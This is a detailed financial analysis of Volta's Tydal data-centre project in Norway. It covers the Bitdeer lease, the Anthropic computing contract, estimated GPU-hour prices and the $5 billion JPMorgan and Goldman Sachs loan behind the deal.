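Volta also needs a network between the racks, more storage, spare parts and installation. If these added 15%, which is only a guess, the total would be $4.8 billion to $5.6 billion. The $5 billion JPMorgan loan that The Next Web reported could therefore pay for nearly all the machines at Tydal. But lenders usually expect the owners to pay for part of the equipment, so either the total is higher than this or the loan has other purposes too.

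The estimates also fit the size of the customer contract. Even with 48,400 GPUs at Bernstein's price, the racks would cost $6.1 billion, well below the $8.2 billion Volta has left after rent.

### The price of an hour

Anthropic would pay about $13.8 million a year per IT megawatt, based on $10 billion over six years for 121 megawatts. This figure doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, but it assumes that Volta delivers the whole $10 billion of service from Tydal, which the companies have not confirmed, according to TheEnergyMag.

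A price per GPU-hour is easier to compare with other offers. Six years is 52,560 hours, so 38,400 GPUs would provide about 2 billion GPU-hours, at just under $5 each. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates of the GPU count, using Morgan Stanley's price for the racks.

| Assumption | GPUs | Cost of the racks | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's 5 megawatts for 16 racks | 27,900 | $3.0 billion | $6.80 |
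| 227 kilowatts for every rack | 38,400 | $4.2 billion | $5.00 |
| Siemens's 103 megawatts for 512 racks | 43,300 | $4.7 billion | $4.40 |
| Nvidia's 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts | 48,400 | $5.2 billion | $3.90 |

These prices cover every hour of the six years, including those in which a machine is broken or idle, so Anthropic's cost per useful hour will be higher. If a fifth of the $10 billion is for other sites, the middle estimate falls from $5 to $4.

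If Volta recovers the rack's full cost within the contract, the rack accounts for $2.10 to $2.40 of the $5. Rent takes roughly another 90 cents, which leaves $1.70 to $2 for the network, electricity, staff, interest and profit. Electricity is probably a small part of this, since each cent per kilowatt-hour adds about 3.5 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour with the site at full load. Volta has to reimburse Bitdeer for the power but may pass the charge on to Anthropic, which would then pay somewhat more than $5.

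Published price lists are a poor guide to whether $5 is a good price in 2026, because they mostly cover older chips and much shorter rentals, and buyers of whole data centres negotiate in private. A rough alternative is to compare rental income with the purchase price. At $5 per GPU-hour, a rack brings in about $3.1 million a year, or 40% of what Morgan Stanley estimates the rack costs. Earning the same 40% on a GB300 rack would take about $2.50 per GPU-hour. Anthropic got a good price if long contracts for GB300 systems cost well over $2.50, but if they cost less, it is paying extra for newer chips or for Volta's financing.

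An hour on a Rubin GPU should also produce much more than an hour on an older one. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin generates text at a tenth of the cost of its GB200 racks and can train a large model with a quarter as many GPUs. The first comparison uses a single model in a demanding interactive setting, and the second is a projection, so Anthropic may see smaller gains. But even if Rubin costs twice as much per hour as the GB300, it will be cheaper to use if it produces more than twice the output.

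The comparison will look worse for Anthropic later in the contract. If Nvidia's next generations of chips improve as quickly, a Rubin GPU-hour in 2032 will be worth much less than one in 2027. Volta may have agreed to lower payments in later years, but if the price is flat, Anthropic gets a bargain at first and then pays the same price for aging machines. It has presumably accepted this because it needs the capacity now.

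### Why Anthropic would buy from Volta

Anthropic's sales have grown faster than its supply of computers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), citing a securities filing of 2 November, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It therefore has good reason to sign a six-year contract, even with a new supplier, if the longer commitment gets it a lower price.

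Volta could also offer an early date because the building already existed. Volta still has to install several hundred racks after the handover, so Anthropic is unlikely to have the whole site before spring 2027, but a new data centre would take much longer. Some obvious alternatives, such as Nscale's new GPUs at Narvik, were no longer available.

Anthropic could in principle have rented the halls from Bitdeer and bought the racks from Dell itself. It would then have needed around $5 billion up front for equipment, and a lease likely to outlast the chips' useful life. Machines, networks and six years of rent come to between $6.6 billion and $7.4 billion on the middle estimate. That leaves Volta $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion of the $10 billion, but most of that may go on electricity, staff and interest, which Anthropic would have had to pay anyway. The extra cost of using an intermediary is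 only Volta's profit plus any additional interest that lenders charge a start-up.

Anthropic could have afforded the sum, but its managers probably had less time to spare than money. Running a site in rural Norway means hiring technicians, keeping spare parts and dealing with a landlord, all for a small addition to Anthropic's total capacity. Under the customer contract, Volta does most of that work.

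The contract also makes Anthropic a little less dependent on its existing suppliers. Amazon and Google sell computing capacity to Anthropic while developing their own AI models, and either might put its own needs first in a shortage. Stanciuc lists CoreWeave as another Anthropic supplier, and WowTale reported talks between Anthropic and SK Telecom about gigawatt-scale data centres in South Korea.

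With that many suppliers, Anthropic can negotiate harder and can cope if any one of them fails. It also spreads its work across different kinds of chips, including TPUs from Google and GPUs from AMD. But Volta uses Nvidia chips, which Anthropic already gets through other suppliers. If Nvidia fell behind with Vera Rubin, Volta and those suppliers could all be late at the same time.

### A small part of Anthropic's commitments

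The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The $10 billion Volta contract is 1.1% of that. If Tydal opened six months late, Anthropic would have a problem with one of its many suppliers, but Volta would have no other site to earn money from.

Several of Anthropic's other deals are larger. The one with Nscale is worth four and a half times as much, and the GPUs from AMD will have two gigawatts of power, more than 16 times the supply for the computers at Tydal. The agreement with Google and Broadcom was Anthropic's biggest at the time it was signed, according to Stanciuc.

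Comparing the contracts by total value can mislead, because they cover different things. Riot's contract is worth $9.1 billion, close to Volta's $10 billion, but over 20 years that comes to $455 million a year, about a quarter of what Volta receives. Given the low annual price and long term, Riot, a bitcoin miner, is probably renting out buildings and power, as Bitdeer does at Tydal, and leaving its customer to supply the computers.

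The three contracts with published prices, those with Nscale, Volta and Riot, total about $64 billion, or 7% of the $895 billion. Most of the rest is presumably in contracts with the largest suppliers, such as Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which have not published comparable totals.

Anthropic can easily afford Volta's share. At the third quarter's rate, nine days of revenue would cover a year of payments for Tydal. But its total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing quickly for years. If they don't, it will have to cut back or renegotiate with suppliers, and a small supplier with one customer would be in a weak position to refuse.

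## The building: Bitdeer's 16-year lease at Tydal

Volta's subsidiary, Volta Tydal AS, leases four data halls from Bitdeer, with electricity and cooling but no computers. The rent rises by 3% every year, so if Anthropic asked Volta for a lower price, Volta could not simply pass the cut on to Bitdeer.

On its earnings call of 10 August, Bitdeer (2026) told analysts that the halls would be completely ready for the customer's GPUs at handover. Bitdeer therefore has to install and test the electrical and cooling equipment before Volta brings in the racks. The contract covers services as well as space, so Bitdeer keeps some duties after handover. It has not listed those services, but they probably include security, maintenance and running the cooling plant, which data-centre landlords usually handle. Volta would then be responsible for faulty GPUs and Bitdeer for faulty cooling pumps, although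 a pump failure could soon stop the GPUs too.

### From bitcoin mine to AI data centre

Two Norwegian entrepreneurs, Lars Naas and Haakon Bryhni, founded the company that runs the site in Tydal's Kirkvollen industrial area. Under Bitdeer's ownership, the site became a large bitcoin mine. In autumn 2025 Bitdeer finished and powered up a 175-megawatt installation there for water-cooled mining machines, according to TipRanks' *Bitdeer mines 511 bitcoins in October*. (Hydropower supplies the site, but Bitdeer's term "hydro-cooling" refers to the water cooling.) At that point, the plan to convert the site for AI was still at the design stage. By the time of Bitdeer's *BTDR Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), workers were already removing the mining machines.

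Bitdeer had good reason to give up a mine it had just completed. In the second quarter of 2026, its own mining brought in $168.4 million and cost about $91 million before depreciation and share-based pay, according to Bitdeer (2026). Based on the average of $44 per megawatt-hour that Bitdeer paid for electricity that quarter, the remaining $77 million works out at roughly $350,000 a year for each megawatt the machines used. Bitdeer's forecasts for the Volta lease imply about $1.6 million per gross megawatt in the first year, more than four times as much. The tenant also buys the computers, so Bitdeer doesn't have to keep replacing machines as it would in a mine.

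Bitdeer (2026) announced Data Center Installations (DCI) as the contractor on 30 March. DCI works only on data centres and similar critical facilities, and its earlier clients include several of Norway's leading operators. It belongs to Sparc Group, a Swedish company that has bought more than 90 installation firms since 2021 and employs just over 1,000 people. DCI's co-founder, Bjørn Arve Olsen, said the way the partners had organised the project gave them "close control over both costs and progress". Contractors tend to say such things when they sign, so his statement is weak evidence of how the work has gone since.

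The mine's water cooling may have been useful for the conversion, as well as its buildings and grid connection, because it must have included a way to remove a lot of heat from the halls. But an AI data centre has to be much more reliable than a mine. If the power fails for a minute, a miner loses a minute's income, while a cluster training a model can lose all the work since its last save, and restarting thousands of GPUs takes time.

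Bryhni, who now chairs the Tydal company, said in August that the site has two grid connections and local hydropower, according to w.media. Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, Haris Basit, called the grid connection one of the most reliable in Europe. Neither mentioned generators or batteries. A second connection helps if one line fails but not if the regional grid goes down, so it is unclear how well Volta could withstand a long blackout. A tenant spending billions on machines would normally insist on backup power, and part of Bitdeer's remaining budget may be for that.

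Bitdeer plans to use some of the waste heat for food production on a neighbouring property. In March it expected the finished site to be Norway's largest operating AI data centre. By August it expected the site only to be among the largest.

### The two halls Volta did not take

The site has 180 gross megawatts, and Volta's four halls use 133 of them. Bitdeer is building two more halls to use the other 47 and expects them to be ready in the second half of 2027. When an analyst asked on the August call why Volta had not taken the whole site, Basit said Bitdeer was keeping the 47 megawatts for its own AI cloud. He added that Bitdeer had not made a final decision and that Volta had shown a lot of interest in expanding the relationship.

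Bitdeer could earn a modest, steady income from rent or make a much larger investment in its own computing equipment. With the same cooling and losses as in Volta's halls, 47 gross megawatts would provide about 43 IT megawatts, which would earn Bitdeer around $82 million a year at Volta's starting rent. Filling that capacity with its own Vera Rubin systems would take roughly 190 racks, costing about $1.5 billion on Morgan Stanley's estimate of the price. Another analyst pointed out that Bitdeer would then also be selling computing capacity next door to a tenant in the same business.

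Bitdeer's founder and chief executive, Jihan Wu, said customers were already asking about the space but that projects in Malaysia would come first. Michael Potter, the chief financial officer, said GPUs are much easier to finance with a good customer. Without one, Bitdeer could hardly afford the racks, so a second lease, to Volta or someone else, looks more likely.

### Signed in June, published in August

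Bitdeer announced the lease twice, which has caused some confusion about its date. On 29 June it said its subsidiary had "executed", or signed, the lease, though it expected meeting the remaining conditions to take up to another month. After the August announcement, several news reports treated the lease as newly signed. Potter added to the confusion on 10 August by telling analysts that the lease "has now been executed".

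Bitdeer signed the lease in June. Its August announcement was the fuller one it had promised, and came about a week later than expected. Bitdeer called the document a "colocation lease agreement" in June and a "colocation lease and services agreement" in August. The parties may have added the services or amended the lease in between, but Bitdeer has not said that they replaced it, so the simplest explanation is that the August name is a fuller one for the same contract.

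Investors reacted very differently to the two announcements. Bitdeer's shares fell about 7% on 29 June, when it disclosed neither the tenant nor the rent, according to The Block. Shareholders evidently saw little value in a conditional lease with an unnamed tenant. On the morning of 4 August, the shares were up 8%, at $12.24, after a bigger jump before the market opened.

The lease has almost certainly taken effect. Bitdeer said in June that it would publish the terms only once that happened, and in its August results Potter described the site's capacity as converted into long-term contracted revenue. The third-quarter results, reproduced on 10 November in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026), still listed the lease among their highlights, at the same value and size. This is weaker evidence than a plain statement that the conditions have been met, but a listed company would be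 unlikely to keep advertising a lease that had lapsed.

Volta can't use any halls until Bitdeer hands over the first phase, and it presumably owes no rent before then. According to TheEnergyMag, Bitdeer may terminate the lease if Volta misses set deadlines for its credit support, which consists of letters of credit worth about $1.3 billion. In an August update that Webull reported, Bitdeer was still expecting the banks to arrange these letters.

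### What Volta pays

Bitdeer has announced the totals but not the rent for each year. Under the published terms, the rent averages about $202 per kilowatt of IT capacity a month over 16 years and rises by 3% a year, which implies a starting rent of about $160. For 121,000 kilowatts, that is $19.4 million a month, or about $232 million in the first year.

With a first-year rent of R, the total after n years is

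R × (1.03ⁿ − 1) / 0.03

With R at $232 million, the total is $4.68 billion after 16 years and $8.0 billion after 24. Bitdeer and its law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, give the same totals. The 24-year match suggests that the 3% increases continue during the eight-year extension. If the rent stayed at its year-16 level, the 24-year total would be about $7.6 billion.

| Year of the lease | Rent per kilowatt a month | Rent for the year | Total so far |
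|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 | $232 million | $0.23 billion |
| 6 | $185 | $269 million | $1.50 billion |
| 10 | $209 | $303 million | $2.66 billion |
| 16 | $249 | $362 million | $4.68 billion |
| 24, if extended | $316 | $459 million | $8.00 billion |

Volta benefits because the rent starts low. It pays $1.50 billion over the six years of the customer contract, compared with $1.76 billion if the $4.7 billion were spread equally over the lease. That leaves about $8.5 billion of the $10 billion for everything else, instead of $8.2 billion, and lowers the rent's share of a $5 GPU-hour from about 90 cents to 75 cents. Volta saves this money when it has the most debt to repay, but its rent is highest in the later years, after the customer contract has ended.

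Volta can choose not to pay about two thirds of the lease's $8 billion headline value. It can leave at the end of year ten without paying a fee. Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark, therefore put the committed part of the lease at about $2.7 billion, as The Block reported. The rent schedule gives the same figure. Another $2.0 billion depends on Volta staying for years 11 to 16, and the remaining $3.3 billion depends on the extension.

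This right could be valuable to Volta. The rent will be about $215 per kilowatt in year 11. Volta can stay at the agreed rent if similar halls have become more expensive by then, and if they are cheaper it can leave or use the threat of leaving to seek a lower rent. Bitdeer has no published right to raise the rent by more than 3%, so it would gain little from a shortage of data centres in the late 2030s. It accepted this in return for ten years of income from a site that had been earning much less.

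### Who pays for electricity

Bitdeer calls the contract a modified gross lease, which means the landlord and tenant split the building's running costs. Volta reimburses the full cost of electricity, and Bitdeer pays most of the other costs, such as staff and maintenance, out of the rent.

Electricity is by far the largest of these costs. Running at full load all year, the four halls would use about 1.17 million megawatt-hours. At $44 per megawatt-hour, the average across Bitdeer's sites in the second quarter, that would cost $51 million, more than a fifth of the first year's rent. Prices at Tydal may be quite different, and every $10 change in the price per megawatt-hour would change the annual cost by almost $12 million. Under the lease, Volta bears that risk unless it has passed it on to Anthropic.

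Bitdeer also has power purchase contracts in Norway. It recorded a $13 million gain on them in the second quarter, which usually means market prices had risen relative to the contract prices. It has not said whether these contracts supply Tydal. If they do, and if "at cost" means the price Bitdeer actually pays, its tenant would benefit from the cheaper power.

### What Bitdeer earns

Bitdeer forecasts a net operating income margin of about 90%, which is the share of rent left after the costs of running the site. Palmer calculated that this income would average $264 million a year, out of $294 million in revenue. Because the rent starts low, the first full year would bring in about $209 million.

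Bitdeer's final profit margin will be much lower than the 90% operating margin. As TheEnergyMag pointed out, the 90% figure leaves out head-office costs, depreciation, share-based pay and interest. Interest and depreciation are among the biggest expenses of any data centre. The figure is still plausible if only running costs are counted, because Volta reimburses the electricity and operates the computers.

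In August Bitdeer had about $500 million left to spend at Tydal, or roughly $4 million for each IT megawatt that Volta is leasing. At the forecast margin, operating income would repay this in less than two and a half years. That calculation excludes the money Bitdeer had already spent. When an analyst asked how much that was, Potter would say only that it was "hundreds of millions of dollars", some of it for the original mine. Including that money lowers the return on the whole site, but only the remaining $500 million matters to the decision to finish the conversion.

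### How Bitdeer means to pay for the work

Bitdeer does not have $500 million in cash. Its cash, including restricted cash, fell from $496 million at the end of June to $214 million at the end of September, according to Jones (2026), in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89%*. Some of the money it spent may have gone into Tydal, which would have reduced the remaining cost, but the company was also spending heavily on other projects.

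Bitdeer's existing business isn't producing the money either. The company lost $377 million in the first nine months of 2026: $159.5 million in the first quarter, $92.3 million in the second and $125.5 million in the third. Third-quarter revenue was 89% higher than a year earlier, but Bitdeer kept only 3.4% of it as gross profit after direct costs, including depreciation. Its bitcoin reserve is also nearly gone, having fallen from 1,502 bitcoins to 150 in the year to the end of June.

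Bitdeer also owed about $1.8 billion in June, including $491 million due to a related party within a year. It spent $32 million on interest in the second quarter. At that rate, interest on its existing debt would use up more than 60% of the first year's operating income from Tydal, before counting any new loan for the site.

Share sales have filled part of the gap. Bitdeer raised $457 million in the second quarter by selling new shares on the stock market, which Potter said was partly to keep Tydal on schedule. In August it registered up to $1 billion more in shares, equal to about 30% of its market value at the 4 August share price. Selling that many would noticeably reduce existing shareholders' portion of the lease income.

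Potter said he would rather borrow against the contracts of individual sites. Bitdeer expects a loan secured on Tydal to pay for all the remaining work and to provide "significant additional capital" for other projects. The lender would look mainly at the lease rather than at Bitdeer's losses. If it counted only the ten years of rent that Volta cannot avoid, charged 8% interest, and wanted operating income to exceed each year's payments by 30%, the lease would support a loan of about $1.2 billion. That would cover the $500 million and leave $700 million for other projects.

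These loan terms are guesses, and a lender could insist on much stricter ones. Any lender will ask whether Volta can keep paying for ten years, so the size of the loan depends heavily on the letters of credit. A loan this large would also reduce what shareholders get from the lease. Interest on $1.2 billion at 8% is about $97 million in the first year, nearly half of that year's operating income.

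Bitdeer has other uses for the extra money. By the end of September it had secured about 332 IT megawatts for its AI cloud and signed customer commitments for that business worth around $2.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). One of its leased sites in Malaysia is to hold 128 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. At about $4 million each, they would cost as much as the work that remained at Tydal in August. Bitdeer is also building a power plant in Canada and a factory for mining machines in Nevada. If lenders offered less than it hopes, it would have to choose which projects to fund, and it would be foolish to cut spending on Tydal, which already has a tenant.

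There seem to be no reports that Bitdeer had closed a Tydal loan by early December. With the first handover less than four weeks away, Bitdeer has presumably paid for most of the work on the first two halls from other sources, such as the share sales. A later loan could still reimburse Bitdeer for that spending, but it matters more for the second phase and the two extra halls.

### Will the halls be ready?

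The two handovers are due on 31 December 2026 and 31 March 2027, with 66.5 gross megawatts in each.

The timetable has already lengthened. When Bitdeer hired DCI in March, it expected to complete all 180 megawatts "as early as" December 2026. By August, only 37% of that capacity was due by the end of the year. The original target was clearly optimistic for the site as a whole, but the builders did not necessarily fall behind, since Bitdeer had worded the target cautiously and had no signed tenant in March. Volta could not install several hundred racks at once, so it loses less from a phased handover than the dates suggest.

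Power is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Bitdeer's August results listed all three phases at Tydal under electrical capacity that was already online.

On the August call, Basit said Bitdeer had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times, and that suppliers had promised to deliver it before the relevant handover dates. Hundreds of people were working on the site. He estimated that about 100 tasks remained, none much riskier than the others. He also said an engineering review had found the dates achievable. Potter was a little more guarded and spoke of "significant work ahead" before the first handover.

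Basit called commissioning, in which engineers test the power and cooling systems together, especially critical. It comes near the end of the work, leaving little time to repair any faults it reveals. A favourable review in August could not rule out such faults because some of the equipment was not yet in place.

Bitdeer's delays at other sites are a reason for some doubt. In autumn 2025 it planned to finish small AI conversions at Wenatchee in Washington state and Knoxville in Tennessee by the end of 2026. By August 2026 it had no date for Wenatchee, where it wanted to change the design to suit newer Nvidia GPUs. It had redesigned Knoxville as a single larger project and postponed it to the third quarter of 2027. At Massillon in Ohio, it expected to switch on 21 megawatts for mining in November 2025, but in August 2026 it was still waiting for electrical components for apparently the same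 21 megawatts.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Tydal. Bitdeer changed its plans for Knoxville partly because customers wanted more capacity in one place, which Tydal already offers. Bitdeer also has a signed tenant and a specialist contractor at Tydal, and its managers have called the site their main priority. Wu told analysts that finishing it would give Bitdeer credibility as a builder of data centres. However, the company has never handed over an AI site on this scale, so its confidence is based more on engineering plans than on experience.

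There is little recent public evidence of the conversion's progress. According to Viseth's report from Tydal, work was still under way on 20 November, which is normal for a site with halls due in December and March. There seems to have been no announcement of a delay or a completed phase by early December. The first two halls could still be ready on time, but a delay of a few weeks would be unsurprising for a conversion of this size, particularly with commissioning at the end of the year.

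If Bitdeer hands over both phases on schedule and Volta starts paying for each at handover, Bitdeer should receive about $203 million in rent in 2027. A month's delay to either phase would postpone nearly $10 million of that rent, and Volta would start installing its machines in that phase a month later.

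## How the deal is financed

Volta has to pay for the computers before the customer pays for any computing. In October it found lenders for most of the cost. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sold a $5 billion loan for the Norwegian project on October 15, according to *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. The banks had to offer investors better terms than they had planned, and Volta will pay one of the highest rates so far for AI infrastructure.

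Volta is borrowing against its customer contract, because few lenders would lend $5 billion on the strength of its own accounts to a company with $300 million of equity and no published revenue. In a typical deal of this kind, a project company holds the contract and buys the machines with a mixture of equity and loans. The landlord gets letters of credit as reassurance. Once the site opens, the customer's payments cover running costs and rent first, then interest and principal, and whatever is left goes to the equity investors.

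Volta has not published the details of its own financing structure. The Business Times names the parent, Volta Infrastructure Holdings, as the borrower and describes the debt as a leveraged loan, the term for loans to companies with heavy debts or weak credit. If the parent is legally the borrower, the lenders may also have a claim on Volta's later sites, whereas lenders to a project company could probably rely only on the Tydal site for repayment. The difference is small while Volta has only one site under contract.

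### What the loan pays for

The loan totals $5.012 billion over six years, but only about $3.7 billion of it is for computers, some 36,000 Nvidia GPUs. The other $1.3 billion is cash to back the letters of credit for the site lease. These figures come from 李's *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that cites the data service PitchBook LCD.

The 36,000 GPUs fill exactly 500 racks. Those racks could draw up to 113.5 megawatts, which leaves 7.5 of Tydal's 121 megawatts for storage, switches and control servers. The GPU count is close to the middle estimate of 38,000 based on the power supply alone. Using 36,000 instead of 38,000 raises the implied price of a GPU-hour from $5 to about $5.30, if the whole customer contract is for Tydal.

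At the prices assumed earlier, 500 racks with their networks, storage and installation would cost between $4.5 billion and $5.2 billion. The loan also brings in less than its face value, because investors paid only 95 cents for each dollar Volta must repay.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Computers, network and installation | $4.5–5.2 billion |
| Cash behind the letters of credit | $1.3 billion |
| Total needed | $5.8–6.5 billion |
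| Cash raised by the loan | $4.8 billion |
| Remaining gap | $1.0–1.8 billion |

On these figures, the chip loan would cover between two thirds and four fifths of the hardware bill. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders agreed in August to advance a similar share, 70% of the cost of its GPUs. Volta's own $300 million could not cover the remainder even if the company spent nothing on staff or other sites. The rest has to come from project equity or an advance payment by the customer, though no report mentions such a payment.

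### The letters of credit

JPMorgan and an unnamed institution were to arrange the $1.3 billion of letters of credit for Volta's rent. The unnamed institution is probably Goldman Sachs, because Goldman later sold the loan with JPMorgan.

A letter of credit protects a landlord better than an ordinary guarantee does. If Volta fails to pay, Bitdeer's subsidiary sends the bank a demand with the documents the letter requires. The bank checks the documents and pays without investigating who is right about the lease, so Volta can't delay payment by claiming, say, that the cooling was faulty. Volta would have to recover the money from Bitdeer afterwards.

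Neither company has published the terms on which Bitdeer can draw on the letters of credit. In commercial leases, the landlord can usually draw if rent is still unpaid after a grace period or if the tenant becomes insolvent. Many letters also last only a year at a time, and the landlord can draw the full amount if the tenant fails to renew or replace one. Bitdeer probably has at least these protections, given the length of the lease.

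If a bank pays Bitdeer under a letter of credit, Volta owes the bank the same amount. 李 identifies the $1.3 billion part of the loan as a "term loan C", whose proceeds stay in a blocked account as security for letters of credit. The bank would repay itself from that account, and Volta would still owe $1.3 billion to the investors who funded it. Most of the risk therefore falls on the loan investors rather than the banks.

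The $1.3 billion is more likely to be cash collateral, although The Business Times reports that it pays rent to Bitdeer. The sum matches the letters that Bitdeer announced in August, and Volta can pay the rent from the customer's payments once the site is running. The newspaper may have confused securing the lease payments with making them.

Volta pays for this assurance by borrowing money it can't spend, at 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. If the account earns the benchmark rate, the arrangement costs Volta about $85 million a year, more than a third of the first year's rent, before any fees for the letters. An established company could probably have obtained the letters on its own credit for much less.

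The letters are worth slightly more than the rent for years seven to ten of the lease, after Volta's customer contract ends and before it can leave. That rent comes to roughly $1.2 billion. Neither company has said that they chose the amount for this reason, but it would address a landlord's most obvious worry. The letters would have to stay at full size until those years, but the loan that backs them falls due after six years, so Volta will need new security for Bitdeer at about the time its customer contract ends.

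Volta must meet deadlines for this credit support to keep the lease, but the dates are not public. Neither company seems to have announced that the banks have issued the letters, but the October sale should have given Volta the money to secure them.

JPMorgan and Goldman also underwrote this $1.3 billion part of the loan, 李 reported, which means they promised to lend the money themselves if investors would not. For the chip loan, they promised only their best efforts to find investors. Without the letters, Volta could lose the building, and nobody would lend against GPUs with no building to house them. The promise was also less risky for the banks than it might seem. If investors had refused, the banks would have lent Volta money that stayed locked up as security for their own letters, so they would have faced about the same loss as if they had issued the letters without collateral.

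### The Azora programme

According to a16z, the $5 billion Azora programme is project equity to be invested alongside bank debt, but The Next Web described it as a pool of financing from a mix of banks.

a16z should know, because two of its partners sit on Volta's board, and its version fits the sums better. It wrote that the programme lets Volta move from one site to the next without raising new equity each time. If the $5 billion had to cover debt as well, it would not pay for even one site like Tydal, which needs around $6 billion. As pure equity it would pay for three to five of them, or perhaps 400 to 650 gross megawatts. That is still well short of the gigawatt in Volta's pipeline.

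The Next Web's description may reflect how investors talk about such programmes, since banks would lend to every project that Azora invests in. In its August report on the loan, The Next Web also called the programme non-dilutive, meaning that the money does not reduce the founders' shares in Volta. Azora's investors would instead own part of each project, and Volta would give up a share of that project's profits to them.

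The companies have not said how much of the $5 billion investors have firmly committed. An asset manager mostly invests other people's money, and a "programme" can mean a plan to fund projects that meet agreed conditions. The $5 billion is therefore better read as an upper limit than as cash Volta can spend.

The October terms make it very unlikely that the Azora programme and the JPMorgan loan are the same $5 billion. Investors in the loan receive a fixed margin, a repayment date and a first claim on at least part of the security, while equity investors receive whatever remains. Volta may count the loan as the bank debt that a16z described as "alongside" the programme, but the loan would then be in addition to the $5 billion of equity.

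The whole JPMorgan loan appears to be for Norway, since both parts pay for things at Tydal. Azora's contribution there is unknown. If Azora fills the entire gap in the table above, it is putting in $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion. Its contribution could be smaller if other investors are also putting in money or if Volta bought the hardware for less than analysts expect.

### How the banks sold the loan

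The banks began offering the loan to investors in the week of 5 October and asked for commitments by the afternoon of 14 October. They had to make the loan more attractive before they sold it on 15 October.

| | First offer | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Margin over the benchmark | 6.25 to 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Price per dollar of debt | 97 to 98 cents | 95 cents |

The lower price cost Volta between $100 million and $150 million in cash. The Business Times also reported stronger protections for investors and a penalty if Volta repays early, but it did not give the size of the penalty or the details of the protections. Volta has good reason to repay early, because it should be able to borrow more cheaply once the site is running. The penalty discourages this, which helps investors who took the risk of the construction period keep earning high interest for a while.

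The benchmark is SOFR, an American overnight lending rate. The banks' first offer would have given investors a yield of 11.21% to 11.75%, according to 李. This implies that the banks expected SOFR to average about 4.5%. Adding the 6.5-point margin gives an interest rate of about 11%. Investors will earn more, roughly 12%, because they paid 95 cents for each dollar they get back.

The interest rate moves with SOFR, so a rise of one percentage point would add $50 million to Volta's interest bill in the first year, unless the company has hedged against it. Volta's income from the customer is presumably fixed, so hedging would make sense, and the lenders may have required it.

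The loan has no credit rating. DiMauro and Hoffman cited a credit-rating provision as one sign that the lenders were nervous, and The Business Times reported that the interest rate will change if Volta obtains certain ratings. Neither report specifies the ratings or the size of the change. Such a clause normally lowers the rate after a good rating, which would give Volta a reason to seek one.

The missing rating also kept away some of the usual buyers. The largest buyers of leveraged loans are collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), funds that buy hundreds of loans and pay for them by issuing bonds. The safety of those bonds depends partly on the ratings of the loans, so a CLO can hold only a limited amount of unrated debt. CLO managers also disliked lending such a large sum to a first-time borrower in an unsettled market.

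The timing was poor because investors were selling technology companies' debt. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% that week. Volta also had to compete for lenders with its customer, Anthropic. The sale of a $42 billion loan for Anthropic, with Broadcom's support, began on 5 October, according to a report from the finance publication IFR that 李 cites. Investors who wanted to lend against Anthropic's payments could instead choose this loan, which was more than eight times as large and backed by a strong company.

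Investors still bought Volta's loan, apparently at its full size, though "skittish" is a fair description of lenders who want 12%. In Indonesia, by contrast, banks missed their October target for selling a $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore, a company that was counting on Nvidia to contract for its unsold capacity. Cape Fear Advisors reported that the terms of Nvidia's support were still unfinished.

No public report seems to confirm that Volta's loan has closed. In a sale, investors agree to buy at a set price. The deal closes when the parties sign the final documents and the money becomes available, usually within days or weeks. Volta's loan has probably closed, since seven weeks had passed by early December with no report of trouble. Cape Fear Advisors' 5 December list of AI financings that have not yet been funded does not include Volta, but this is weak evidence because its list of completed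 deals doesn't include Volta either.

### Borrowing without a backstop

The October reports don't contradict a16z's claim that Volta had no backstop from a hyperscaler or Nvidia, and the interest rate supports it. w.media described the letters of credit as a "credit backstop", but they protect only Bitdeer. The lenders can rely on the contract, the machines and Volta's own value.

Many of the deals behind Anthropic's other computing capacity have such a backstop. Epoch AI counted five data centres that developers are building for the cloud company Fluidstack, which will supply Anthropic. The project companies for these sites have borrowed $15.2 billion, including $3.25 billion for the River Bend site of Hut 8, a bitcoin miner like Bitdeer. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At the Lake Mariner site, owned by the miner TeraWulf, Google can either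 pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a sum that goes towards the debt. The lenders there charge 7.75% interest.

Google is also backing the senior debt in a $16 billion package for a Texas site with Anthropic as its main tenant, according to Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*.

Google and Broadcom provide this support because they produce Google's TPUs together, so each new TPU site brings them business. They had no such reason to support Tydal, which uses Nvidia's GPUs.

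A strong customer can help a neocloud borrow on better terms, as CoreWeave's loans show. CoreWeave is larger and older than Volta, but its own credit is rated junk, which means rating agencies consider it riskier than an investment-grade borrower. Moody's still gave its March loan an investment-grade rating of A3, and the loan's margin was 2.25 points, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*. The security included contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

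In May CoreWeave borrowed against contracts with two customers below investment grade. It paid a margin of 4.5 points, twice as much, even though investors wanted to lend more than it sought, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. By August the margin was 5.5 points for a loan that depended partly on Anthropic's payments, The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reported. CoreWeave also guaranteed that loan with its own assets.

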